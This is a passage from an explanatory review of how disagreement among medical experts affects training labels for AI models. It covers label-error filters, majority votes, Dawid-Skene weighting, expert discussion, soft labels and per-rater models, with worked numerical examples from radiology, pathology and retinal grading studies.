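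By contrast, label quality made little difference when the researchers used the inaccurate labels only for *pre-training*, a first round of training before a second round on clean labels for another task. Pre-training helped in most cases. In the largest collection, the worst labels had a Dice score of only 0.39 against the originals, but labels from the same AI model were still useful for pre-training. Jaus and colleagues suggest that a network learns the general structure of the body in the first round and the details in the second. A hospital with little expert time should therefore spend it on the labels for the final task. This advice is based on AI models' errors, and nobody has shown that it holds for experts' errors.

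### Finding wrong labels automatically

Experts rarely have time to recheck a whole training set, so developers use models to find suspicious labels. The usual method relies on networks learning general patterns before they memorize errors. Between those two stages, a network's predictions will differ from many of the wrong labels.

Bernhardt and colleagues give each case a priority score:

priority = −ln(probability the model gives to the recorded label) − ambiguity

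The first term is large when the model's prediction contradicts the label. The second is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when the model gives every possible label the same probability. The score subtracts this entropy to move ambiguous cases down the list, because they may take many expert verdicts to settle. The following invented X-rays show how the score works.

| Recorded label | Model's estimated chance of pneumonia | First term | Ambiguity | Priority |
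|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pneumonia | 95% | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| No pneumonia | 55% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Pneumonia | 95% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

An expert would look at the first X-ray first, because the model clearly contradicts its label.

The researchers tested the approach on 26,684 chest X-rays, about 12.6 percent of which had wrong labels when judged against a later review by a panel of radiologists. Most of these errors came from software that had extracted labels from radiologists' reports. A basic version of the method, which left out an ambiguity term that had made little difference on these X-rays, needed only a third as many new verdicts as random selection to raise the share of correct labels to 90 percent. The relabelling was simulated, with new verdicts drawn according to how confident the panel had been, so the savings with real radiologists might be larger or smaller.

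Some filters delete suspicious cases instead of sending them to an expert. *Automated detection of poor-quality data* (Dakka, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes one that trains several models and removes the cases they consistently fail to classify. Several of the researchers work for Presagen, which used the method to develop a commercial product.

The filter worked well on artificial errors. After the researchers flipped 30 percent of the labels in a set of cat and dog pictures, a model trained on the set was 63.1 percent accurate. Removing the pictures the filter marked as suspicious raised accuracy to 94.7 percent. The filter found 88 percent of the flipped labels, but about 1,000 of the 7,578 pictures it removed must have been labeled correctly. It failed when half the cat and dog labels were wrong. With four types of vehicle, where the theoretical limit is 75 percent wrong labels,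 it still worked at 70 percent and failed at 80.

When Dakka and colleagues applied the filter to 5,856 real chest X-rays of children, it flagged about 200 as uninformative and none as mislabelled. A radiologist then read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged X-rays without seeing their labels. Cohen's kappa between the radiologist and the original labels was about 0.65 for the unflagged X-rays and 0.05 for the flagged ones, so the filter had evidently picked out hard cases. Dakka and colleagues conclude that the flagged images contain too little information for a firm diagnosis, but one radiologist's disagreement can't establish that, because the physicians who made the original labels may have been right.

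Deleting such cases can make a model look better without making it more useful, because children with hard-to-read X-rays will still come to the hospital. This is especially likely if the developer also removes the cases from the test set.

Filtering out labels that a model disagrees with is particularly risky for rare diseases. Suppose 20 of 10,000 scans show an unusual cancer that resembles a harmless cyst, and an expert has labelled all 20 correctly. A model trained on thousands of cysts will classify these scans as benign with high confidence, so the correct labels look like errors. If the filter deletes them, the next model has no examples of the cancer to learn from. Bernhardt and colleagues show a milder example, in which their model confused lung nodules with signs of pneumonia and flagged a correct label as an error.

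Having people check what the filter finds is therefore safer. *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* describes this approach for recordings of operations. Several models together select the frames on which they do worst, and people correct the labels by hand. An expert who recognizes the unusual cancer can then keep its label. But the filter won't flag the flat cancers that every radiologist calls benign, because the model has learned to classify them as benign too.

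## When does combining several verdicts give a better label?

For questions that have a right answer, combining verdicts improves a label when each expert is more likely to be right than wrong about the case and the experts make different mistakes. If most experts would misjudge the case, a majority vote is even less likely to be right than a single verdict.

### Majority votes

Suppose three radiologists judge whether a nodule is malignant. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time, which lowers the error rate from 20 to 10.4 percent.

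On a harder nodule, each radiologist might be right only 40 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352, so the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time, and adding more radiologists lowers that figure further.

| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
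| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

Most training sets contain both kinds of case. Suppose radiologists are right 90 percent of the time on the easy four fifths of the scans and 40 percent of the time on the hard fifth, so their overall accuracy is 80 percent. A majority of three is then right on 84.8 percent of scans, compared with 89.6 percent if each radiologist were 80 percent accurate on every scan. With 101 radiologists, the majority's accuracy falls to about 80 percent, because it gets nearly every easy scan right and nearly every hard one wrong.

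Voting works well for removing labels that only one annotator would choose. In *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, majority labels contained fewer false positives than any individual annotator's labels, even when the researchers left out the most experienced annotator. Inexperienced annotators may use too many labels because they are afraid of missing something, and a vote removes many of the extra labels.

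However, a majority vote can miss more findings than a single expert would. If three radiologists each independently spot a subtle fracture 40 percent of the time, the majority marks only 35.2 percent of such fractures. Marking a fracture whenever at least one radiologist sees it would catch 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4 percent. But if each radiologist also wrongly marks 5 percent of healthy scans, this rule raises the false alarm rate to 14.3 percent.

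### Averaging scores when errors are correlated

For numerical ratings, developers can average the scores. Suppose each rater's error has variance s², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The sum of n errors has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs², where the second term comes from the pairs of raters. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average's error = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding raters shrinks the second part of this formula but not the first. With independent errors (r = 0), averaging ten raters cuts the error variance to a tenth of a single rater's. With r = 0.3, three raters reduce the variance to 53 percent of a single rater's, and ten reduce it to 37 percent. No panel can get it below 30 percent, so even a thousand such raters are no better than about three independent ones.

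Developers can't work out r from how much the raters disagree. The difference between two raters' scores has variance 2s²(1 − r), so raters with s² = 4 and r = 0.5 disagree as much as raters with s² = 2 and r = 0. Averaging a large panel would remove nearly all the error variance in the second group but only half in the first. Developers need a reference standard to find out which group they have.

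Unclear instructions are one source of shared errors. A manager of a pathology project told Freeman and colleagues that half the experts had understood a question one way and half another, which made at least half the data useless. Adding raters wouldn't have solved this, because each new one would have been as likely to misread the question as to read it correctly. The team learned to test its instructions before starting the full job.

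### Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

A majority vote counts a careful expert and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They developed the method for patient records, but it works for any task in which several raters choose among the same categories.

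The method starts with provisional labels, for example from a majority vote. It then alternates between two steps, which Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version, sets out:

1. Estimate each rater's error rates from the current labels, such as how often she calls a malignant slide benign. Also estimate how common each label is.
2. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every case. A label's probability is proportional to how common it is, multiplied by the chance that each rater would give the verdict she gave if that label were true.

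The probabilities from the second step then replace the provisional labels in the first. If a slide has a 70 percent chance of being malignant, it counts as 0.7 of a malignant slide and 0.3 of a benign one. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure".

For example, suppose pathologists A, B and C each label the same 160 slides as malignant or benign. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each pattern of disagreement is as common as its reverse, so A alone says "malignant" as often as A alone says "benign".

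| Who disagrees with the other two | Slides | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Chance that the majority is right, final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 86 | 99% | 99% |
| B | 30 | 91% | 95% |
| C | 30 | 91% | 95% |
| A | 14 | 64% | 32% |

In the first round, A matches the majority on 146 slides, or 91.25 percent, while B and C each match it on 130, or 81.25 percent. If only A calls a slide malignant, either A is right and B and C are both wrong, which gives 0.9125 × 0.1875² = 0.032, or A is wrong and B and C are both right, which gives 0.0875 × 0.8125² = 0.058. The majority therefore has a 64 percent chance of being right, since 0.058 / (0.032 + 0.058) = 0.64.

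In the next round, these 14 slides count only partly in favour of B and C, so the estimated accuracy of B and C falls and A's lone verdicts become more credible. The estimates eventually settle at 95 percent accuracy for A and 75 percent for B and C, and the 14 slides get A's label. This happens because A agrees with each colleague on 116 slides, while B and C agree with each other on only 100. If the estimates are correct, the new labels are right 95 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the majority vote.

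This reasoning assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Suppose B and C trained at the same hospital and both mistake a certain kind of scar for cancer. They would agree with each other more often, which would raise their estimated accuracy and lower A's, even though A was right about the scars. The method also needs raters who are right more often than not, because three pathologists who were nearly always wrong would agree with one another as often as three who were nearly always right.

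Hard cases also violate the independence assumption, according to slides from a tutorial at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. If raters all do worse on blurred images, their errors will cluster there. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the model to estimate how difficult each case is, how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easy its label is to guess.

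In the tutorial's example, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. The Dawid-Skene labels were right about 93 percent of the time, three percentage points more often than a majority vote. The majority vote did better in the cell-labelling project by Si and colleagues, where the annotators were experts. A senior pathologist decided each cell's final category, and a majority vote of the four original pathologists matched it 90.3 percent of the time. Dawid-Skene matched it 89.3 percent of the time, and four other statistical methods also did worse than the vote.

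Si and colleagues suggest that weighting helps little when all the raters are reliable. The number of categories may also matter. With 34 categories, the method has to estimate 34 × 33 = 1,122 error rates for each pathologist from about 3,600 verdicts, so many of the estimates must be very rough. The senior pathologist also worked from the four pathologists' annotations, which may have favoured the majority's answer.

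Weighting can also reduce a rater's influence because they hold a different standard. The psychiatrist who gave almost every answer a 2 for "boundaries" applied a consistent standard, but Dawid-Skene would give these scores almost no influence on the labels because they hardly varied.

STAPLE (simultaneous truth and performance level estimation) applies the same idea to outlines of organs or tumours. It treats each pixel as a case and each outline as a set of yes-or-no verdicts. It estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the organ or tumour, how often each rater includes pixels that do, and how often each rater leaves out pixels that don't. The assumption that errors are independent is again doubtful, because a rater who draws a boundary too far out gets a whole row of neighbouring pixels wrong.

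### Settling disagreements by discussion

Discussion lets experts show each other what they saw, whereas votes and weights use only their verdicts. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared a majority vote with a discussion among the same three retina specialists in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. The specialists independently graded 1,813 retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale, then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

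The discussion changed 113 of the majority grades, raising 97 and lowering 16. By the final grades, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The majority vote had caught 88.1 percent of these, and the individual specialists between 74.4 and 82.1 percent. Much of what people overlook in these photographs is easy to point out. Three general ophthalmologists also graded them, and their majority differed from the specialists' consensus most often because of a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and next most often because of an artifact, such as a dust spot on the lens. The specialists also used the discussion to agree on more precise boundaries between grades.

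These figures show how much discussion changes the labels, but not how much more accurate it makes them. The consensus was the reference standard, so it was counted as correct by definition, and the specialists never discussed photographs on which they had all made the same mistake.

Krause and colleagues also credit the discussed grades with improving their AI model. They used 3,737 discussed photographs, about 0.22 percent of the development images, to choose the model's settings. The model's AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model. But the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer network design. Sharper images alone had raised the earlier model's AUC to 0.960. Nobody tuned the same model on majority grades for comparison, so it is unclear how much the discussions contributed.

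Duggan, Reicher and colleagues tested whether discussion makes labels more reproducible in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021). They had two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays. If a rule for combining verdicts removes individual quirks, the two panels should agree more closely after using it. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between two single radiologists, and between the two panels under three such rules.

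| Finding | Single radiologists | Majority vote | Present if anyone marks it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (whitish areas in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

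The majority vote was more reproducible than a single radiologist's label for all six findings. Discussion helped a good deal with fractures and fluid in the lungs, but little or not at all with the other four. Radiologists often missed a fracture but accepted it as soon as a colleague pointed it out, so marking a fracture whenever any of them saw one worked as well as discussion. They often couldn't agree whether a faint spot was really a nodule, and discussing it didn't make the image clearer.

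Discussions can also help train other raters. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020), three retina specialists labelled 499 photographs and discussed in writing the 170 they disagreed on. Ten less specialized eye care professionals then labelled 36 of the disputed photographs and saw where their answers differed from the specialists'. One group also read the specialists' discussions.

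Afterwards, both groups labelled 36 similar photographs. The group that had read the discussions improved more on one of four diagnoses, a blocked retinal artery, where its accuracy rose from 83 to 93 percent. The groups did not differ on the other three. If the discussions had no effect, four comparisons would still produce at least one such result about 19 percent of the time. This kind of training may make the raters' errors more correlated, since everyone learns from the same three specialists.

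### Does the most senior or persuasive expert decide?

A common objection to discussion is that the most senior or most vocal expert may get their way regardless of the evidence. Duggan and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the radiologists comment in writing, in random order and without knowing who the others were. In one case, two of the three radiologists considered a heart normal, so a majority vote would have recorded it as normal, but the third measured its width relative to the chest and convinced them otherwise.

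But anonymous discussion doesn't guarantee the right answer. The two panels discussed the same possible pneumothorax and reached opposite conclusions, so at least one was wrong. Neither Duggan and colleagues nor Krause and colleagues compared anonymous discussion with open discussion, so we can't tell from their results how much seniority or persuasion would have mattered. A developer can look for signs of such influence by recording each expert's verdict before the discussion. If the group nearly always adopts the same person's initial verdict, the label is effectively one expert's verdict.

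Relying on a senior expert is reasonable if she is more accurate. Suppose two radiologists are each right 80 percent of the time, and a senior colleague who is right 95 percent of the time decides when they split. They agree on the right answer in 64 percent of cases and split in 32 percent. The final label is right in 94.4 percent of cases (0.64 + 0.32 × 0.95), compared with 89.6 percent if the third radiologist were also right 80 percent of the time.

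### How the label depends on the panel

The majority label for a contested case can depend on who is on the panel, as with the atypia slide that went to 27 pathologists. Abdalla and Fine (2023) examined this in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, using the CheXpert test set, in which eight annotators had labelled 500 chest X-rays for 14 classes. They simulated different panels by repeatedly drawing from the eight annotators and measured how well the panels' labels agreed.

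Suppose five of the eight annotators mark a finding and three do not. Of the 56 possible panels of three, 40 would record the finding as present by majority vote and 16 as absent. Of the 56 possible panels of five, only 10 would record it as absent. If seven of the eight had marked the finding, every panel of three would record it as present. The choice of annotators therefore mainly affects the labels for findings with low agreement.

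In the study by Duggan and colleagues, agreement (alpha) between the two panels was only 0.30 for fluid in the lungs and 0.37 for nodules, even after a majority vote. A larger panel makes such labels more stable, but it doesn't correct mistakes that most radiologists make. Abdalla and Fine recommend that developers report how noisy their labels are and use soft labels where appropriate.

### More verdicts per case or more cases?

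If unlabelled cases are plentiful and errors are random, a developer should usually label as many cases as possible with one verdict per case. A case whose label has a chance e of being wrong is worth (1 − 2e)² of a correctly labelled one, by the formula in the last section. The next table applies this to a budget of 3,000 verdicts from radiologists who are each right 80 percent of the time.

| How the developer spends 3,000 verdicts | Cases labelled | Wrong labels | Equivalent number of correctly labelled cases |
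|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict per case | 3,000 | 20% | 1,080 |
| Two per case, and a third if they split | about 1,293 | 10.4% | about 811 |
| Three per case | 1,000 | 10.4% | about 627 |

Under these assumptions, collecting one verdict per case is better than taking a majority of three, whatever the radiologists' error rate. The advantage is smallest when the radiologists are barely better than guessing, but even then a majority of three yields only about 75 percent as much information for the same total number of verdicts.

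Asking for a third verdict only when the first two differ produces the same labels as always asking for three. It saves money because two radiologists who are each right 80 percent of the time agree on 68 percent of cases, and those cases don't need a third verdict.

The calculation changes if the cases themselves are expensive, as when a scan requires a new patient, a consent form and an hour on a machine. In this example, three verdicts per case become the better choice when obtaining a case costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a verdict. If the developer asks for a third verdict only after a split, the threshold falls to about 0.8 times. For a rare disease, a hospital may already have labelled every scan it has, so it can buy only further verdicts.

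Adding more cases also doesn't help with findings that radiologists usually miss, such as the subtle fractures in the earlier example. Several readings per scan would help if the developer recorded a fracture whenever any radiologist found one, or had the radiologists discuss their disagreement.

Test sets need more verdicts per case than training sets. *AI Deployment* (2024) notes that training can tolerate some noise but that high-quality test data are important. Developers often reserve their most careful labelling for test data. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (2019) describes how a team used software to extract labels from the written reports on more than 560,000 X-rays, because labelling so many by hand was impractical. Krause and colleagues trained their model on about 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades and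 saved the specialists' discussions for the few thousand they used for tuning and testing.

A developer who suspects all the experts make the same error would do better to spend part of the budget on biopsies or follow-up scans for a sample of cases.

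## What is gained by training on the disagreement itself?

A model trained on experts' disagreement can learn which cases they find hard, and in some medical studies such models also diagnosed more accurately. Most of the gains so far are small, though, and a disagreement doesn't show whether the dissenting expert made a mistake or applied a different standard.

### Why keep the split?

A majority vote treats dissent as error. Aroyo and Welty challenged this in 2015, calling it a myth that every case has a single true label. In Borgohain and Mariathas's summary of their argument, disagreement also comes from ambiguous content, incomplete guidelines and differences between raters. Basile and colleagues argued that researchers should model disagreement when they evaluate a system, without forcing a consensus. Plank showed in 2022 that raters' labels vary across language tasks and questioned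 tests that allow only one right answer per case, according to *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026).

A label chosen by vote can hide how much the experts disagreed. When 27 pathologists read the atypia slide, the most common verdict was "atypia", but fewer than half of them chose it. A slide that all 27 called atypia would get the same label, although the patient whose slide divided them has far more reason to want a second opinion.

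Disagreement can also carry information about the raters. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They used the labels in different proportions, and some pairs of raters agreed more often than others. If the sentences alone had caused the disagreement, the raters' labeling patterns should have been more alike.

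### Soft labels

Developers usually train on soft labels with the *cross-entropy* loss:

loss = −Σ qₖ ln pₖ

Here qₖ is the share of raters who gave verdict k, and pₖ is the probability the model gives to that verdict. For the scan on which two of three radiologists marked pneumothorax, a model that puts the probability of pneumothorax at 99 percent has a loss of 1.54, and one that puts it at two-thirds has a loss of 0.64, the lowest possible. With the majority label, the losses would be 0.01 and 0.41, so training would push the model towards certainty.

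A model trained on radiologists' disagreement predicts how likely a radiologist is to report a finding. If radiologists often miss the finding, that probability will be lower than the probability that the finding is present.

One objection is that three verdicts are too few to measure the share of experts who would mark a finding. If 70 percent of all radiologists would mark a finding on a particular scan, and a developer asks three of them at random, all three will mark it about 34 percent of the time, and the developer will measure the share as 100 percent.

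| Radiologists who mark it | How often this happens | Soft label | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 34% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 44% | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 19% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0 of 3 | 3% | 0.00 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Suppose 70 percent of radiologists would say "yes" to a scan, and three chosen at random label it. All three say "yes" 34 percent of the time, in which case their labels show no disagreement. A majority says "no" 22 percent of the time. The soft label for a single scan is therefore very noisy.

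However, a model learns from many scans. If it can't distinguish between a thousand of them, their soft labels will average close to 0.70, and that average is the prediction with the lowest loss. Majority labels average 0.78, so a model trained on them will overstate the consensus however many scans it is trained on. Single verdicts would also average 0.70, so a developer who only wants to predict the share of experts giving each verdict doesn't need three verdicts per scan.

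Pooling works less well for unusual cases. With only 15 verdicts on five similar scans, the estimated share would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. A large network may also memorize the verdicts each scan happened to receive instead of averaging over similar scans.

Pooling also doesn't correct a measure of disagreement that is biased for each scan. In the example, two randomly chosen radiologists would differ 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Treating the three-vote shares as exact gives an average of only 28 percent, because three matching verdicts count as perfect agreement. The entropy of the shares is too low for the same reason, and *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* criticizes earlier work for not addressing this. To correct the estimated chance that two raters differ, a researcher can simply calculate the share of pairs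 of different raters who disagree, which averages 42 percent.

### One output per rater

Soft labels don't record who gave each verdict. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether that information helps. The study used about 126,500 retinal photographs, which 54 ophthalmologists and trainees graded for diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale. Each doctor graded only some of the photographs, and different doctors agreed on the grade only 55 percent of the time.

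The baseline network learned from soft labels. Another network had 31 outputs on top of shared layers, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the others together. Its loss for a photograph was

loss = −Σ ln(probability that doctor i's output gives to doctor i's grade)

summed over the doctors who had graded it. The other outputs didn't count for that photograph. Given a new photograph, the network predicted what all 31 would say and averaged the predictions.

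Guan and colleagues then trained a weight for each output. For every training photograph, they took the outputs for the doctors who had not graded it and adjusted the weights so that the combined prediction matched the grades the photograph had received. An output therefore gained weight if it helped predict other doctors' grades.

They tested the networks on 3,547 photographs that three retina specialists had graded and discussed until they agreed.

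| Training method | Wrong grades on the test set |
|---|---|
| Soft labels | 23.8% |
| Labels from a method that estimates each doctor's reliability | 23.7% |
| One output per doctor, plain average | 21.9% |
| One output per doctor, one weight each | 20.6% |
| One output per doctor, weights that vary by photograph | 20.6% |

The best network graded about 115 more photographs correctly than the baseline. One likely reason is that separate outputs can learn each doctor's threshold. A strict doctor can call an eye "moderate" when a lenient doctor calls it "mild", and a soft label treats that difference as uncertainty about the eye. Letting the weights vary by photograph brought no further gain, perhaps because the doctors' strengths were too similar.

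The gain was smaller on whether the disease is at least moderate, the question that decides whether a patient sees a specialist. The error rate fell from 9.9 to 9.1 percent. Training on all five grades instead of only the yes-or-no answer made a bigger difference, lowering the error rate from 11.3 percent to the baseline's 9.9 percent.

Guan and colleagues used the differences between doctors to get closer to one adjudicated grade. Their method did not preserve different standards, since its weights would reduce the influence of a doctor with an unusual but defensible threshold.

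The study is old, and later methods handle raters more flexibly. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) describes networks that learn a numerical profile of each rater and use it together with the case. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, needed no training for one of their systems. They showed a language model examples of a rater's earlier labels, asked it to label a new text as that rater would, and combined the answers into a soft label.

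### Predicting where experts will split

To find out which patients need a second opinion, a hospital could train a classifier on soft labels and see how widely it spreads its probabilities. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) argue that it is better to train a separate model on the disagreement itself.

Suppose two equally large groups of patients have identical-looking retinal photographs but different medical histories. The doctors know the histories, and they all call one group healthy and the other diseased. A classifier that sees only the photographs will give each diagnosis a probability of 50 percent, which wrongly suggests that the doctors are evenly split. A model trained to predict disagreement would learn to predict none, because its target for every one of these photographs is zero.

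Raghu and colleagues calculated the target for each photograph as

disagreement = 1 − Σ qₖ²

with qₖ again the share of doctors who gave grade k. They divided the values into high and low and trained a network to tell the two apart. This needs at least two verdicts per photograph, unlike learning the average shares.

The direct method reached the AUC of 0.78 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.77 for the best classifier-based method. Its advantage was small but consistent. On a separate set of photographs with an adjudicated grade, it predicted where the doctors' majority would differ from that grade with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.79. Its advantage was larger on artificially blurred pictures of everyday objects and house numbers, where the model had all the information the labels were based on. Missing information is therefore probably not the only reason the method works.

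This study also supports the case for pooling. The network ranked new photographs by how far doctors' grades differed from the adjudicated grade. Although most of its training photographs had only one to three grades, its ranking was about as accurate as one based on five doctors' actual grades. The comparison gave the doctors' ranking an advantage, because their five grades were part of the data that defined the correct ranking.

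The approach may not transfer to written answers. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* notes that few researchers have tried to predict disagreement from text, and Borgohain and Mariathas reached an AUC of only 0.58 on HealthBench.

### Breast and skin cancer

Newer medical studies show that experts tend to split on cases that look different from those they agree on. Jaroensri, Wulczyn and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for histologic grading of breast cancer*, had three pathologists score features of each tumour from 1 to 3. One feature was how abnormal the cell nuclei look. When all three gave a 1, the model assigned a high probability to 1. As more chose 2 or 3, that probability fell and the probability of a 3 rose, although the model was given only the slide.

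These in-between scores reflect the pathologists' uncertainty, but they didn't clearly predict cancer progression any better. Jaroensri and colleagues tested how well versions of the model's total score ranked patients by how soon their cancer progressed, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The continuous version scored 0.58, a version rounded to whole numbers 0.59, and the usual three grades 0.60. The margins of error are about 0.05 either way, so a small benefit from the continuous version is still possible.

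Disagreement over the outline of a skin lesion is associated with malignancy. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, collected 2,394 images that at least two people had outlined. The average Dice score between outlines was 0.791 for benign lesions and 0.753 for malignant ones, probably because malignant lesions often have irregular edges. The gap is real but small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.22), so poor agreement on one lesion is weak evidence that it is cancer.

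The researchers then trained networks to predict the diagnosis and the agreement between outlines together, using

loss = α × diagnosis loss + (1 − α) × agreement loss

An α of 0.9 worked best. With α at 0.1, where agreement dominated, all three network designs diagnosed lesions less accurately than networks trained on the diagnosis alone.

The researchers tested three network designs on five datasets with α at 0.9. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the share of cases a network gets right within each diagnosis, averaged across diagnoses. It rose in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The gains ranged from 0.8 to 13.8 points, with a median of 2.8, and three comparisons account for about half of the total gain.

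It is unclear how much of this came from expert disagreement in particular. The researchers compared the joint networks only with networks trained on diagnosis alone, and another extra task, such as predicting the lesion's size, might have helped too. Novices drew or approved some of the outlines, and some came from software. Most images had just two outlines, and on 23 images the outlines didn't overlap at all. For one of these, the network predicted a Dice score of 0.635, which Abhishek and colleagues consider more plausible than the recorded zero. Here too, pooling seems to have corrected a noisy measurement.

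### The 2025 shared task

The most direct recent comparison of methods comes from a competition called Learning With Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes how 15 teams predicted people's judgements of sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams could predict the share of raters who chose each label, the label each rater gave, or both.

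The three teams with the best overall soft labels each predicted individual raters first and then combined the predictions. This fits the result from the retinal photographs, where modelling each doctor separately and averaging the predictions worked better than modelling the doctors' average judgment directly.

Predicting individual raters' labels was much harder when there were many raters. In the irony dataset, with its 506 raters, the winning team got 28.9 percent of individual labels wrong. Always guessing the most frequent label got 31.6 percent wrong, and no other team did significantly better than that. The best systems did far better on two datasets with only four raters each, but they could also use the raters' written explanations, which most training sets lack.

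Examples of a rater's past labels helped the winning system a lot, while the rater's age, gender or background made almost no difference. Another team's smaller model did benefit from information about raters' nationality and ethnicity.

The irony results also show how noisy soft labels can be when used for testing. The winner's predicted shares were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that ignored the text. Each text had about five verdicts. If 30 percent of people find a reply ironic, the share among five raters will differ from 30 percent by about 17 points on average, so even a system that predicted the true share exactly would have looked inaccurate.

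The competition used no medical data, and every rater in the test had also appeared in training, so it doesn't show whether a system could predict a newly hired radiologist's verdicts. Both of the organizers' baselines ignored the text, so the results also don't show how much better the competing systems are than one trained on majority labels.

### Is the dissenter wrong or following another standard?

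A soft label preserves a dissenting expert's judgment and a majority label removes it, whether she made a mistake or applied a legitimate standard of her own.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, try to separate these possibilities statistically. They write the label that rater i considers right for case j as

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is the shared interpretation and δᵢⱼ is that rater's lasting departure from it. Difficult cases, raters' general tendencies and momentary slips then add further variation to the label the rater actually gives. If δᵢⱼ is always zero, there is one right answer and it makes sense to combine verdicts. If it is often large, a developer should consider modelling the raters separately.

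One proposal is to have raters judge one another's labels to find out whether they disagree about a single shared answer or follow different standards. If the raters all struggle with the same cases and otherwise behave alike, one shared answer is plausible. If certain raters consistently accept each other's labels and reject those of others, the raters probably follow different standards.

They applied their framework to 500 pairs of sentences that four people had labelled, explaining their choices. Two months later, the same people judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. A label could then be counted as an error either because it departed from the consensus or because the person who gave it later rejected it.

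| Definition of error | Variation between sentence pairs | Variation between raters |
|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| The rater later rejects her own label | 0.05 | 1.19 |

The values are standard deviations on the scale of the statistical model. The source of the errors seemed to depend largely on the reference standard. Errors depended mainly on the sentence when measured against the consensus, but almost entirely on the rater when measured against the raters' own later judgement. However, four raters are too few to estimate the variation between people precisely.

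Asking dissenters to review their own verdicts is a practical way to find slips. A physician who overlooked a sentence will probably withdraw her verdict when she sees the answer again. But one who never learned that fever can be an emergency in newborns will stand by hers, and so will one who has good reasons for a different standard. Telling lasting ignorance from a considered view therefore requires evidence from outside the verdicts, such as a medical guideline or what happened to the patient. For questions of taste or values, there may be no such evidence.

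### Estimating competence from clinicians' overrides

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose estimating clinicians' competence separately when a system learns from their overrides of its advice. They work at the company Altitude and say the idea came from a live deployment. In their example, an AI system recommends starting a heart failure drug. An experienced physician checks the patient's blood values and accepts. A recently trained nurse practitioner agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug alone, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. Another early-career clinician accepts, as she does with 95 percent of all recommendations. Only the physician's response gives much information about whether the advice was good.

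If 35 of 50 clinicians override the advice because they lack confidence, an ordinary model will conclude that the drug is a poor choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. To prevent it, they extend the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that someone prefers one option:

P(clinician prefers action a to recommendation r) = σ((β₀ + β₁κ) × (R(a) − R(r)))

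R is the score of an action, σ is a function that converts any number into a probability, and κ is the clinician's estimated competence in that field, from 0 to 1. A higher κ makes choices follow the scores more closely. The system repeatedly estimates each clinician's competence from how well the current scores predict their choices, then updates the scores, giving more weight to competent clinicians.

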